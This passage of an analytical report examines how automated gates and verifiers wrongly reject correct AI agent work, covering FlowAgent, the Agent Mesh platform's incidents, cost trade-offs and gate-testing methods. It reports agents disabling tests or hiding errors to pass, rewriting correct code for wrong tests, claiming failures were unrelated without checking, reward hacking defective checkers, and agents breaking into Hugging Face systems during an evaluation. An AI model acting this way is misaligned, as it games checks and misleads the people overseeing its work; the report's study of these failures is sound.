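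These 2024 models were working on short, self-contained functions, and their tests were consistently wrong rather than flaky. The one-in-six figure therefore doesn't predict how a current agent would do in a large codebase, where it can read the surrounding code and rerun the test. The problem remains, though. *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains separate agents to write tests and repair code, reports that feedback from generated tests can help or harm a repair depending on how good the tests are. *TDD-Agent* (2026), another system that writes its own tests, reports that in less than 10% of its failed cases the agent changed correct code to satisfy a wrong test or discarded valid tests to suit wrong code. Because that is a share of failures, it doesn't show how likely a false rejection is to cause damage.

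Without evidence about the cause of a failure, an agent can apparently also err in the other direction and wrongly decide that the failure has nothing to do with its work. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend the same software over several stages, found 367 stages that ended with a failing test. In 321 of them (87.5%), the agent stated that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It usually had not checked this by running the test on the code from before the change. The 367 do not include stages in which an agent kept editing until the tests passed, so the figure does not contradict Danjou's account.

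### Checking a failure before starting a repair

*Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, a Google repair agent that starts automatically when tests fail on a developer's proposed change. Before attempting a repair, it filters out tests that were already failing in the shared codebase and tests that Google knows to be flaky. It also excludes very large changes, changes made by automated tools and changes that the developer has since edited.

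After its launch in October 2025, FlowAgent received 2,567,829 changes with failing tests, and the filters removed 70% of them. Ziftci and colleagues report only the filters' combined effect, so nobody outside Google can tell how many of those failures were flaky. On average, a repair attempt made 21 tool calls and used 424,149 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The agent probably uses about as many of both on a false failure that the filters miss.

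Screening is especially useful here because FlowAgent's prompt allows only a list of modifications that will fix the failing tests, with no option to answer that the change is fine. Some of its suggested fixes made tests pass by disabling them or hiding the error, and others undid the developer's change. Ziftci and colleagues do not link these fixes to flaky failures, but an agent that has to turn a false failure into a pass has few other options.

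A filter based on past results cannot detect a test that has only just become flaky. It will also skip some genuine failures, since known flaky tests catch real faults too. Skipping a genuine failure is less serious in FlowAgent than in a gate, because the developer still sees the failure and only loses the automatic repair.

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a check that needs no history. Engineers reviewing an agent's repairs complained that many of the tests had already been fixed by the time the repair arrived, and one wrote that a repair addressed what was "almost certainly a flaky test". The team added a test run before the agent starts to confirm that the test fails reliably. One more run is little work compared with 21 tool calls, but it will not catch a flaky test that fails both times.

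A test can fail on every run because someone else's change broke the shared codebase, not because of the change being tested. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (Huang, Alencar da Costa and colleagues, 2026) studied such failures in seven Apache projects by searching developers' comments on 77,354 failed builds for words such as "unrelated". The search flagged 10,316 builds, or 13.3%. The true share could be higher, because developers do not always write down that a failure is unrelated, or lower, because some of the flagged comments were mistaken.

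Huang and colleagues treat these failures as separate from flaky tests because the build really is broken. But the developer whose patch is waiting still gets a false rejection. The remedy also differs, because a rerun with the patch would fail again, while running the same test without the patch would immediately reveal most of these failures.

The study reports that developers "likely invest a median of 4 hours" in recognising an unrelated failure, though its own table gives a median of 5.24 hours. It measured the time between the automatic failure notice and the first comment calling the failure unrelated, so either number is a reasonable estimate of delay but a poor estimate of effort. In one example, the notice appeared at 04:50 and a developer replied about 19 hours later, presumably after doing other things.

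### The parts of one false rejection

CQSE's $5,171 is the price of a month of flaky tests. To choose settings for a gate, its owner needs the cost of one false rejection. For a gate on an agent's work, that cost has six parts:

C_R = reruns + agent turns + human triage + delay + harm to working code + abandoned work

The list leaves out repairing the verifier because a repair prevents later false rejections and should be weighed against the listed items.

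| Part | Where to find it | Available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | CI logs | 0.02 cents per test at CQSE |
| Agent turns | Agent transcripts and token bills | 21 tool calls and 424,149 tokens per FlowAgent run |
| Human triage | Time sheets or ticket records | 2 min 16 s, or $5.67, at CQSE |
| Delay | Timestamps of the rejection and the eventual merge | A median of 4 to 5 hours before someone called the failure unrelated in Apache projects |
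| Harm to working code | Code history, with trusted tests run before and after each repair | At least 12 of 155 correct programs in Chen and colleagues' experiment |
| Abandoned work | Closed pull requests and ended agent sessions, judged by hand | None in these studies |

These figures come from different settings, so they can't be meaningfully added up, but they give an idea of which parts matter. If tokens cost $2 per million, an average FlowAgent run would cost 85 cents, much less than a developer's investigation at CQSE. Harm could be much larger. Suppose finding and undoing a regression takes one hour, which costs $150 at the rate Leinen and colleagues assumed. If 4% of false rejections lead to a regression, the expected harm is $6 per false rejection, more than the $5.67 for triage. At the one-in-six rate from the HumanEval experiment, it would be $25.

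The length of a delay is easy to measure, but the harm it does is hard to estimate. A four-hour delay matters little if the developer has other work and nobody needs the change, but it can matter a lot just before a release. At Google, developers made their next edit within 27 minutes of a test failure half the time, which suggests that many of them did not wait long.

Abandoned work is the hardest part to observe. A regression may show up later, when another test fails or a customer complains. But when an agent gives up on a correct patch, the log contains a rejection followed by a closed request, just as it would for a defective patch, and no later event exposes the error. The only way to estimate how much correct work is abandoned is to have someone judge a sample of abandoned outputs without relying on the gate's verdict.

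### When a looser gate pays

A looser gate refuses less correct work and passes more defective work. It pays when the savings exceed the added harm:

correct outputs × fall in β × C_R > defective outputs × rise in α × C_A

C_R is the cost of a false rejection and C_A the cost of a false acceptance. The earlier example of three permitted runs had 800 correct and 200 defective outputs. β fell from 18% to 0.6%, and α rose from 5% to 14.3%:

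800 × 0.174 × C_R > 200 × 0.093 × C_A  
139 × C_R > 18.6 × C_A

The looser gate avoids 139 false rejections and adds about 19 false acceptances. Three runs are therefore better than one only if a false acceptance does less harm than about 7.5 false rejections.

That comparison leaves out the option of two runs. The next table shows the total harm from both kinds of error for the same 1,000 outputs, expressed as an equivalent number of false rejections. It ignores the resources that reruns use, which were tiny at CQSE but might not be for a slow test suite or a verifier that calls a language model.

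| Cost of one false acceptance | One run | Two runs | Three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 false rejections | 164 | 65 | 62 |
| 5 false rejections | 194 | 123 | 147 |
| 10 false rejections | 244 | 221 | 290 |
| 20 false rejections | 344 | 416 | 575 |

If a false acceptance is five times as bad as a false rejection, allowing up to three runs is better than allowing one, but allowing two is best. Most of the benefit comes from the second run, which leaves few correct outputs for the third to rescue, while the third lets through nearly as many extra defects as the second. Each additional run should therefore be judged by what it adds, and the third is worth allowing only if a false acceptance is less than about 2.4 times as bad as a false rejection.

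With the limit of 7.5 and CQSE's price of $5.67 per investigation, three runs would be better than one only if an escaped defect cost less than $43, or 17 minutes of a developer's time. Many escaped defects cost more. Leinen and colleagues cite expert estimates that fixing a severe defect costs about 100 times as much after release as early in development, and fixing a less severe one about twice as much.

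CQSE may still have been right to allow five reruns, because the rise in α in this example is a worst case. With the more realistic figures from the earlier discussion of reruns, where three runs leave β at 3.4% and raise α to 8.75%, the limit is about 16 false rejections. If none of the defects were intermittent, α wouldn't rise at all, and the looser gate would be better however harmful an escaped defect was. CQSE's developers noticed no increase in escaped bugs during the five months after the change, which is mildly reassuring, but people take longest to notice intermittent bugs.

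The limit also rises as more of the agent's work is correct. With the original error rates and half of the outputs correct, three runs would be better than one only if a false acceptance did less than 1.9 times as much harm as a false rejection. If 95% of the outputs were correct, the limit would be about 36 times. A team that sets its gate for a weak agent and keeps that setting for a much better one will probably have a gate that is too strict.

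A team can use the same rule to decide whether a gate is worth having. Removing a gate lowers β to zero and raises α to 100%. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, the verifier for retail tasks refused 16 correct runs and 83 invalid ones. Removing it would be worthwhile only if a false acceptance did less than a fifth as much harm as a false rejection, which is unlikely for a shop. In a smaller trial with airline tasks, the verifier refused 7 of 17 correct runs and 25 of 41 invalid ones, and the limit was still only 0.28. However, most of the runs in both trials were invalid. If 80% of the retail runs had been correct, the verifier would have been worth keeping only if a false acceptance did more than 1.15 times as much harm as a false rejection.

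C_R can also depend on which agent receives the rejection. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) tested agents that answer questions using search results, some of which the researchers had corrupted. A verifier sampled each result twice and passed it on only if the two versions were similar enough. Otherwise the agent received a message that there were no results. With 30% of results corrupted, the verifier accepted 527 of 1,043 (51%), none of them corrupted. At that rate, two independent samples are both clean 49% of the time, so the verifier was apparently also discarding clean results whenever the other sample was corrupted.

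This strict gate raised the scores of an agent built on a Qwen model by 0.5 to 5.9 points, depending on how many results were corrupted, but lowered the scores of an agent built on a Llama model by 1.7 to 4.8 points. The Llama agent seems to have lost more from the missing results than it gained from protection against corrupted ones. Prompting the agents to be sceptical, without withholding any results, improved both agents' scores at every level of corruption.

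## An agent platform whose checks blocked correct work

In August 2026 Mazhar Shaikh, Anurag Rajkumar Bombarde and Harshal Pathak published *Agent Mesh*, a study of failures on a platform where AI agents build whole applications. The platform takes a description of the software, divides the work into components, such as a backend service or a frontend, and assigns each to an agent. The agent writes tests and code and repairs whatever fails, with gates at nearly every step. The projects are fairly small, with a median of 78 source files and 2,231 lines of code across 15 archived runs.

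The study covers 147 numbered incidents across 81 identified runs. In twelve of them, the platform's "enforcement layer", meaning the gates and restrictions around the agents, blocked correct work. Shaikh and colleagues had not expected this and think it is the finding most likely to apply elsewhere. An agent whose correct work fails a gate usually tries to comply, fails again in the same way and continues until its budget runs out.

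### How the developers confirmed a cause

The platform's developers logged each incident as they diagnosed it, before anyone planned a study. They used stored records to measure the resources each incident used, counting recorded agent turns rather than estimating them.

For most incidents, the developers confirmed the cause by undoing the fix and checking that the failure came back. In one case they used a diagnosis to predict the value that a failing test would report in the next run, and that value then appeared three times. They also recorded diagnoses that turned out to be wrong, such as their belief that a service was publishing events twice, which measurements disproved.

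This is good evidence about individual causes but weak evidence of how common they are. The people who built the platform also diagnosed its failures and mostly recorded the interesting ones, so 12 out of 147 is not a rate. The study also can't be used to calculate β, because nobody counted how many correct outputs the gates handled. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* could measure β for its verifier only because it had an independent judgment of every run.

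Problems in the software around an agent seem to be common. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) examined about 57,780 development records from 30 open-source agents and classified 26,174 as related to this software. But that count covers all kinds of development work, so it doesn't show how often a check rejected correct work.

### A repair confined to the wrong files

When a component failed, the platform diagnosed the failure and listed the files that the repair should involve. The agent could then read and write only those files. In one incident the diagnosis was wrong and the defect was in a file that was not on the list, so the agent could neither find the defect nor fix it. The agent spent 107 turns without an accepted write, and the platform lost the component.

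The restriction was consistently wrong, because the list would exclude the same file however often the agent tried. The earlier examples involved finished, correct patches that were rejected, but here the component was defective and the platform blocked the repair it needed.

The platform did not record tokens per task, so the exact cost of the 107 turns is unknown. If each turn used about 20,000 tokens, as a FlowAgent tool call does, they would have cost around $4 at $2 per million tokens. The lost component was probably worth much more than that.

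A diagnosis can also guide a repair without confining it. In *Loc2Repair*, Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) had small language models predict which files a repair would need to change, then gave the predictions to a larger model as suggestions. The larger model could still read and edit any file. On SWE-bench Verified, the first predicted file was right 61% to 65% of the time, so restricting the larger model to that file would have kept it from the right one in more than a third of the problems. As suggestions, the same predictions raised the share of problems solved from 44.7% to about 49%. Al Awad and Ivanov did not test a strict limit, so how much worse it would have been is unknown, but their results show that a diagnosis can help even when it is often wrong.

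### A log that nothing emptied

One of the services the agents built published events, which are messages telling other services that something has happened, and a log recorded them. The platform ran its agents in a protected workspace that rejected unauthorised changes. The developers deliberately put the log outside this workspace so that a cleanliness check would not undo it. This also put the log out of reach of any clean-up process, and it accumulated 21 events over four hours and six runs of the check.

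One test expected exactly one event and found three. According to Shaikh and colleagues, it was counting events from earlier runs, so the component would fail no matter how good its code was. A difference between two kinds of test revealed the cause. The tests that checked several services together emptied their log each time, but the tests of a single service never did. The developers found 35 such logs on disk, the oldest four days old.

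The published numbers are not quite consistent. Six runs reportedly published three events each, which makes 18, not 21. It is also unclear why a test that could see the whole log counted only three events. If one run publishes three, a test that expects one might fail even with an empty log, unless the events came from different tests within the run. Running the same test on an emptied log would settle the question.

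If the diagnosis is right, this was a state-dependent verdict, and a rerun would have made the problem worse by adding events to the log. *Agent Mesh* lists the incident separately from the twelve, among effects that outlast the task that caused them.

### A probe that knew one way to log in

Once the components have passed their own checks, the platform starts the complete application and sends it requests as a browser would. This probe found three defects that every earlier check had missed. In one, the navigation menu linked to pages that no agent had created.

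One run had passed all earlier checks, and an independent verifier had approved it before it reached the probe. The probe recognised only bearer tokens, which are credentials that a client sends with each request. The platform's services instead rely on a gateway that checks who the user is and adds that identity to the request. The probe called a service without this identity, the service correctly rejected the request as unauthorised, and the probe reported a defect.

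No repair could pass the probe. Declaring a security scheme in the service only made the probe report the opposite error. The run repeated the same loop six times in about an hour, with an identical error signature each time. The probe was consistently wrong, and the developers fixed it by making it identify itself the same way the gateway does.

### A stall detector that could not see progress

Agents do sometimes get stuck. One agent on this platform made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes before a person stopped it. Every call succeeded, so a limit on errors would not have ended the loop. The platform therefore also stops agents that appear to be making no progress.

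The platform's stall detector compared the identifiers that each failed attempt reported and treated the repair as stalled if they stayed the same. For one class of failures, the only identifier was the name of the failing check, which was the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none. The detector therefore stopped every repair of this kind in the third round. A second mechanism was supposed to give an agent more attempts when its number of failures fell, but it counted the same identifiers, always found one, and so never granted extra attempts.

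In one run, all six components had reached completion at one point, but only three remained at the end. The first component to be stopped had been improving steadily, from a crash before the tests could start to five failing tests and then to two, both caused by a single missing dictionary key. It would have been right to refuse to release the unfinished component, but the detector wrongly reported that the repair was making no progress, and it would have made that error every time.

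The developers changed the detector to ignore identifiers that a repair method always reports, and they made both mechanisms use the same measure of progress. They then replayed one repair that was improving and one that was stuck. With the change, the improving repair continued and the stuck one stopped. Without it, the improving repair again stopped in the third round. This is one of the better tests in the study because it checks for both kinds of error, although it used only two replays.

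Other products have similar trouble. In *Too aggressive loop detection*, a thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, a user complains that the editor stopped an agent while it was trying to reach a button beyond the edge of the page. Another user could not test several tools on one server because the loop detector treated calls to different tools as a loop. Cursor's staff called it a known issue. One participant liked the interruptions because a stuck agent can waste a lot of tokens. A separate thread, *False positive loop detection when using custom model (qwen3-coder-plus)*, is closer to the *Agent Mesh* case. It reports that the detector stopped an agent for writing repetitive reasoning text before tool calls that were all different. These are individual complaints and don't show how often the problem occurs.

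Looking only for exact repetition avoids most of these mistakes but misses some loops. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a detector that reminds the agent after five calls with the same tool and identical arguments, and ends the run after eight such calls that all fail. It would have sent a reminder during the 54-call loop but not stopped it, because the calls succeeded. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) adds a language model that reads the agent's last 24 actions. The model is instructed to count changing failures as progress and to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress. That rule would probably have let work continue on the component that went from five failing tests to two.

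There is good reason for such leniency. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) notes that stopping a run to save tokens also gives up any success that would have come later. However, *Failure as a Process* also reports that continuing to repair rarely helps once a run is longer than successful runs usually are.

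### Why reruns would not have helped

The repair restriction, the probe and the stall detector account for three of the twelve incidents. The table classifies the other nine based on Shaikh and colleagues' descriptions.

| What the platform did | Recorded cost | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a coding pattern from the framework's own documentation | 16 refused writes in four services | Consistently wrong |
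| Identified code that loads initial data by its function name, and so missed the platform's own | 3 corrections and 2 rounds with a stronger model, component lost | Consistently wrong |
| Demanded initial data for every dependency | 11 requirements that nobody could meet, recovery budget spent | Consistently wrong |
| Demanded records that this type of run does not produce | Failure of a run that had passed everything else | Consistently wrong |
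| Left settings of the test tools unstated | 6 and 8 escalated corrections | Consistently wrong |
| Mistook an empty file from the test runner for an unauthorised edit | Identical evidence until the component failed | State-dependent |
| Checked the quotations in an appeal against only one file | 3 genuine quotations refused | Consistently wrong |
| Accepted an appeal against the wrong file | Component lost | Consistently wrong, but an acceptance |
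| Sent a failure to every component that shared a test scenario | 5 components reopened, 3 damaged | Consistently wrong |

None of the twelve looks like random flakiness. Eleven seem to come from a rule that would produce the same wrong result every time. In the twelfth, a rerun could have helped only if someone had first removed the empty file and the test runner had not recreated it.

Random flakiness may still be common on agent platforms. The way the developers collected and confirmed incidents favours stable errors, since a failure that disappears on the second attempt may never reach the log, and one that comes and goes is harder to confirm by undoing a fix.

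Several gates were wrong because they treated every run the same way. The platform's mode for components that are too large to divide skips many of the steps related to testing. The final verifier still required a record that only those steps create, so it failed a run that had passed all its other checks. Runs in this mode were also the first to reach a working preview in a browser. The skipped steps might have been blocking a lot of good work, but the developers chose the mode for particular components, so runs with and without it are not comparable.

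The case in the last row caused the most direct damage to working code. A test failed because of a fault in two components, and the platform reopened all five that listed the same scenario. The agents for the other three had nothing to repair, and all three broke something that had worked. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with faulty tests, a model broke only about one in six of the correct programs that the tests rejected. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the experiment counted many programs, while the developers presumably logged this incident because of the damage. After they changed how the platform assigns failures, it reopened two components in the same case.

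The losses cannot be added up, because some are measured in turns and others are refused writes, repair loops or lost components. The summary of the twelve cases is also unreliable. Its range of 107 to 943 agent turns takes the upper figure from a different problem, in which the platform's instructions named only files that the agents were not allowed to change. The agents spent 71 minutes on that problem, and nearly half of their turns went into reading and searching. The summary's claim that the work in all twelve cases later proved correct is also false, because the component behind the 107-turn figure had a real defect.

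### Testing the gates at start-up

For the remedies, *Agent Mesh* reports only what happened before and after each change. There was no comparison group, and the platform was also changing for other reasons, so the results show that the remedies work as designed but not how much they help. The study also proposes separate verdicts for different kinds of refusal, which the developers had not yet built. A rule that sets aside conflicting test results was already running, but the study reports no outcome for it.

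The platform now tests its own gates whenever it starts. Thirteen gates must accept a set of examples that the developers have independently verified as correct, and if any gate rejects one, the service does not start. The test takes about 36 milliseconds. The developers also damaged each gate's example and checked that the gate rejected it, to make sure that the gate does not accept everything.

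Such a test would catch the gate that rejected a documented coding pattern, if someone had included that pattern among the examples. It would not catch the event log problem, because that check gave a wrong result only after events had accumulated. It probably does not cover the probe either, since 36 milliseconds is too short to start a whole application. A few accepted examples also provide little evidence about β. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their gates on 62 harmless edits without a false rejection, and could still conclude only that the rate was below 5.8%.

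Refusing to start when a gate is faulty exposes the error before any agent has done any work, while the developer who changed the gate is probably still around. Starting without the gate would avoid the interruption, but would let through the defects it was there to catch.

Fixed examples mainly protect against mistakes someone has already thought of, but a trial run can reveal others. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage other agents, tries out its checks on a real run and then examines every failure. Some failures reflect the difficulty of the task, while others are what it calls a "false-kill", such as when a check rejects an equivalent answer because its text pattern is too rigid. *ClawArena-Team* loosens those checks and then confirms that each one still fails deliberately altered work. This takes much more effort than 36 milliseconds of automatic testing, because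 someone has to decide which failures were deserved.

Shaikh and colleagues also require each guard, a check added after an incident, to fire when they deliberately reintroduce the fault. They deleted two guards that no deliberate fault could trigger. Deleting them removed false reassurance more than false rejections, since a guard that never fires doesn't block correct work. The deletions could still prevent a false rejection if a guard would have fired on correct but unusual input that nobody had tried.

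### Widening a restriction after two refusals

The developers also loosened the restriction that had used up 107 turns. After refusing an agent's request for a file twice, the platform now adds the file to the permitted set. They treat repeated requests from the agent that owns a file as evidence that the diagnosis was wrong. In one run the new rule admitted five files that the old rule would have kept out, including one whose refusal had caused a component to fail the day before. This shows that the rule has an effect, but not that the agents were right about each file.

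The rule resembles a gate that accepts a change if any of three runs passes. But a repeated request is weaker evidence than a rerun, because an agent that is wrong about a file may ask for it as persistently as one that is right. Ownership is the better safeguard because it keeps a mistaken edit within the agent's own component, where the tests may still catch it.

The looser rule looks sensible because a wrong admission risks an unnecessary edit, while the wrong refusal used up 107 turns and lost the component. The limit on reading was even harder to justify, because reading a file cannot break it.

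### Appeals against a gate

Bhardwaj and colleagues expect people to notice soon after a gate starts rejecting legitimate work, "because someone complains". A complaint is less likely when the gate refuses an agent, because agents tend to comply. The platform in *Agent Mesh* therefore let agents appeal by quoting evidence from the project's files. Two of the twelve incidents came from this appeal process.

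In one of them, the agent quoted three real lines from the material it had been shown, but the platform refused them because it checked only the file the agent had named, which didn't contain them. An agent should be able to cite any source it can see.

The other error did more damage. An agent had diagnosed a problem correctly, but the platform matched the diagnosis to the wrong file, which the platform itself had generated, and accepted the appeal. Accepting it blocked every remaining way to repair the component, which then failed. If the platform had refused the appeal, the agent could have tried something else. Accepting the appeal would have done less harm if the platform had kept the other repairs available until it confirmed the cause.

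A controlled experiment suggests that agents can make good use of a way to report faulty checks. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with defective checkers, which rejected valid solutions or used incorrect test data. Gomez counted how often the models cheated by writing a fixed answer into the program or editing the tests. In some runs the models had a tool for reporting the problem to an independent authority, in some they had a written policy against cheating, and in some they had both. Each condition had 360 runs.

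| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The models solved about as many problems with both measures as with neither (52.5% and 50.6%), so they apparently weren't using the tool to give up early. Their reports correctly identified a defect 99.4% of the time. But the benefits varied, and one Gemini model cheated slightly more often when it had only the tool or only the policy. The test used only nine problems, so the averages may be quite different elsewhere.

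Gomez connects these results to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Some of the evaluation's tasks were impossible as configured, and the agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the defects. OpenAI's review listed difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns. An agent on the *Agent Mesh* platform had less scope for workarounds because it had only seven tools and no command-line access.

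The 99.4% does not measure how often agents would object to a checker that is right. Gomez also ran nine problems with sound checkers, but only without the reporting tool. On a real platform most rejections may be correct, so even a low rate of appeals against them would matter. Suppose 5 of every 100 rejections are wrong, and an agent appeals against half of these and 5% of the correct ones. It would make about seven appeals, and only two or three would be justified. A platform that accepted them all would overturn nearly two correct rejections for every wrong one.

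## Testing hand-written gates with work known to be correct

The start-up examples in *Agent Mesh* show that each gate accepts a few correct outputs. Estimating β requires many more correct outputs, and the developer has to know they are correct without relying on the gate. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a set of such outputs to test the gates in their catalogue of 69 agent tasks, which range from reconciling a financial ledger to writing commit messages.

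Each task comes with a flawed starting file, a written requirement and a gate. Most of the gates (44) are small custom programs. Others check a file against a schema (a formal description of its permitted structure) or run a test suite. None uses a language model.

### Labels that do not depend on the gate

The test starts with a file that an agent has repaired and the gate has accepted. A program then edits the file. Each type of edit is labeled harmless or damaging before the gate checks the result. Emptying a file, for example, is labeled damaging because an empty file can't meet any task's requirements. Refusing a harmless edit counts as a false rejection, and passing a damaging one counts as a false acceptance.

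Using the gate to help label the work would be easier, but it would hide the gate's errors. Researchers who test software by planting faults in it have long had trouble with edits that change a program's text but not its behaviour. No test can catch these edits, so researchers try to remove them from the count. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that removing every edit the gate missed would bring a test suite's measured α down to zero however bad the suite was, because the removed edits would include all its false acceptances.

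The same thing would happen to β. Suppose a gate refuses 10 of 100 harmless edits, and the developer takes each refusal as a sign that the edit was harmful. Only the 90 accepted edits would still be counted as harmless, so the measured β would fall from 10% to zero.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also isolated the editing program from the gates. An automatic check fails if the program imports a gate, opens a checker's source code, treats a task differently because of its name or runs another program. Because the developers could still remember the gates they had written, five AI coding agents also wrote damaging edits. The agents saw the requirement and the accepted file but not the checker, and had to satisfy the requirement's wording while defeating its purpose. One edit kept the heading of a required contract clause but negated the obligation under it.

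A label can be wrong even when it was assigned without consulting the gate. One agent changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and labeled the invoice as no longer matching the order. The gate correctly passed it because the numbers are equal. If the developers had trusted the label, they would have changed a sound gate to refuse valid invoices.

The choice of starting files probably makes the test understate β. The gate had already accepted all of them, so the harmless edits cover only work that resembles accepted work. A correct solution that the gate refuses from the outset never becomes a starting file. For example, one gate in the catalogue tests readability by checking that sentences average no more than 25 words. It would refuse a clear text that averages 26, but a small edit to a text that averages 15 would not reveal this.

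### No false rejections in 62 harmless edits

After repairs, the gates made no errors on either kind of edit:

| Who made the edits | Label | Edits | Gate errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing program | Harmless | 62 | 0 | β: 5.8% |
| Editing program | Damaging | 171 | 0 | α: 2.2% |
| AI agents | Damaging | 38 | 0 | α: 9.2% |

The program's edits cover 57 tasks and the agents' edits cover 10. Each rate needs its own denominator. An earlier version of the paper calculated α, the false-acceptance rate, by dividing by all 271 edits, including harmless ones that a gate can't falsely accept. It therefore reported a combined upper bound of 1.4% instead of 1.8%. The agents wrote no harmless edits, so their set provides no information about β, the false-rejection rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues record β for that set as "not measured" rather than zero.

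The zeros come from gates that the developers had already repaired using the same tests. Before the repairs, the tests had found 47 defects in gates that had passed review and shipped. In two of the 47, the gate refused correct work. The first measurements also looked better than they should have, for two reasons. They covered only 34 tasks, and 84 of the program's 233 edits later dropped out because checkers reported that they had failed when the files were actually bad.

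Even without the repairs, zero observed errors would not mean a zero rate. If trials are independent, the chance that a gate accepts n correct outputs in a row is (1 − β)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of β at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − β)ⁿ = 0.05  
β = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 62 edits this gives 4.7%. Gates with a β of 4.7% would still accept all 62 edits in one test out of twenty. The 5.8% in the table comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious. The "rule of three" used in medicine approximates the bound as 3/n, or 4.8% here.

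The 5.8% is an upper bound, because 62 edits are too few to rule out rates below it. It doesn't suggest that the gates refuse about one correct output in 17. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, warns that the rule can likewise make a side effect that nobody has observed seem more common than it is.

Some standard methods make the opposite mistake. An ordinary bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, notes that when every result is zero, this method produces an interval from zero to zero. A developer who relied on that interval would conclude that β was exactly zero, whether they had run 62 trials or only two.

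*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, when a trial reports no adverse events, how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied. Here the number studied is small for each gate, because the 62 edits are spread over 57 tasks, or about one per gate. After a single acceptance, the upper bound on one gate's β is 95%. The 5.8% figure therefore describes the catalogue as a whole, and we can infer almost nothing from it about any particular gate.

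### A fresh set of edits

They do not do much better on thoroughness, at least for α. The 171 damaging edits came from applying three operations to 57 tasks: emptying the file, filling it with blank space and filling it with meaningless text. All three destroy the file's entire contents, so the labels are certain, but the edits mostly test whether a gate can detect a total loss of content.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then froze the gates and tried edits that kept a file's structure but removed its content, such as deleting everything beneath a document's headings. They recorded the results before repairing anything. The gates accepted 14 of 60 damaging edits, an α of 23.3% (95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%).

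Ten of the 14 gates had a rule about every item in a collection, such as "every dataset has a permitted licence", which an empty collection satisfies. Another three checked for required headings but not for enough text under them. The developers had already fixed this fault in a different gate, but not in these three.

The same gates thus had a measured α of zero with one set of edits and 23.3% with another, and β must also depend on the choice of edits. The gates accepted all 35 harmless edits in the new test, which puts an upper bound of 9.9% on β for edits of this kind. This is mildly reassuring, but a program can establish that an edit is harmless only if the edit is fairly simple, while a gate is most likely to refuse correct work that looks quite different from what the gate's author expected. A better test of β might be to have agents who have not seen the checker write alternative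 solutions, and have someone confirm that these meet the requirement.

The 23.3% also depended on relabelling. At first the gates seemed to have accepted 21 of 67 damaging edits. The developers reviewed all 21, found that seven had the wrong label, and removed those seven from the count. One task, for example, forbids fixed pauses in test code. The edit had deleted the bodies of the test functions, and the pauses with them, so the file met the requirement.

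However, they reviewed only the edits that the gates had accepted, and the other 46 kept their labels. The gates' verdicts therefore determined which labels were checked. If one of the 46 was harmless, its refusal was a false rejection that the test counted as a success. If there were two such edits, they would make 44 correct files together with the 35 harmless edits and the seven mislabelled ones. The gates would have refused two of the 44, so β would be 4.5% instead of zero. Mislabelled edits are probably rarer among the refusals, since a good gate accepts harmless edits, but reviewing the other 46 files would have shown whether there were any.

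### Two gates that refused legal input

Before building the set of edits, Bhardwaj and colleagues read the catalogue's own checkers and tried them on hand-written inputs. They found six defects: four false acceptances and two false rejections.

One gate checked commit messages, the short descriptions that developers attach to code changes. Under the convention used in the task, a message begins with a type, such as "feat:" for a new feature, and an exclamation mark before the colon warns that the change will break software that relies on the old behaviour. The gate wrongly rejected messages with this mark. The other gate checked that a project names an exact version of each library it depends on. It rejected entries that requested a library's optional extras or contained certain spaces, although the specification allows both.

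Both gates were consistently wrong, and the commit gate could also have made correct work worse, because an agent could pass it by deleting the exclamation mark. Other developers would then receive a breaking change without the warning.

The developers checked which of the six defects were documented for each gate, and found three of the four false acceptances but neither of the two false rejections. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest this is because someone who writes a check thinks about the bad work it should catch, and often notices and writes down what it will miss. If they had thought of a legal input that the check refuses, they would probably have changed the check rather than documenting the problem.

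This explanation is plausible, but six cases are too few to establish it. Three of the six defects had been disclosed. If disclosure were unrelated to the type of error, both false rejections would still fall among the three undisclosed defects one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). The six are also not a random sample. The same project wrote the gates, found the defects and judged the documentation, and its developers could find a false rejection only by thinking of legal input that the gate's author had overlooked. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore claim no rate, but they go too far when they say that introspection "provably" fails to reveal false rejections.

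The hypothesis is still useful for finding test cases. A published specification usually contains examples of legal input, written by people who have never seen the gate. Running the gate on each example might well have exposed both errors.

Fixing a false acceptance can also create a false rejection. One of the agents' edits made a project depend on a library version that nobody had released. A gate can catch this with a list of known releases, but once the list is out of date, the gate may refuse a version released last week. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that absence from such a list should not count as proof that something does not exist. They still expect β to rise as reference data ages.

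One proposal for monitoring gates over time is to run a fixed set of files through them at successive versions of the code. This would catch a gate that starts refusing files it used to accept, but not one that refuses files mentioning last week's release, because no file in the old set mentions that release. The set therefore needs new correct work from time to time.

### Running each correct output several times

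Each edited file received one verdict. That is reasonable for this catalogue, where nearly all the gates are deterministic and work offline, but a single verdict can't reveal flakiness. For a gate that uses a network, a shared database or a language model, the developer should run the gate several times on every known-correct output and record each verdict.

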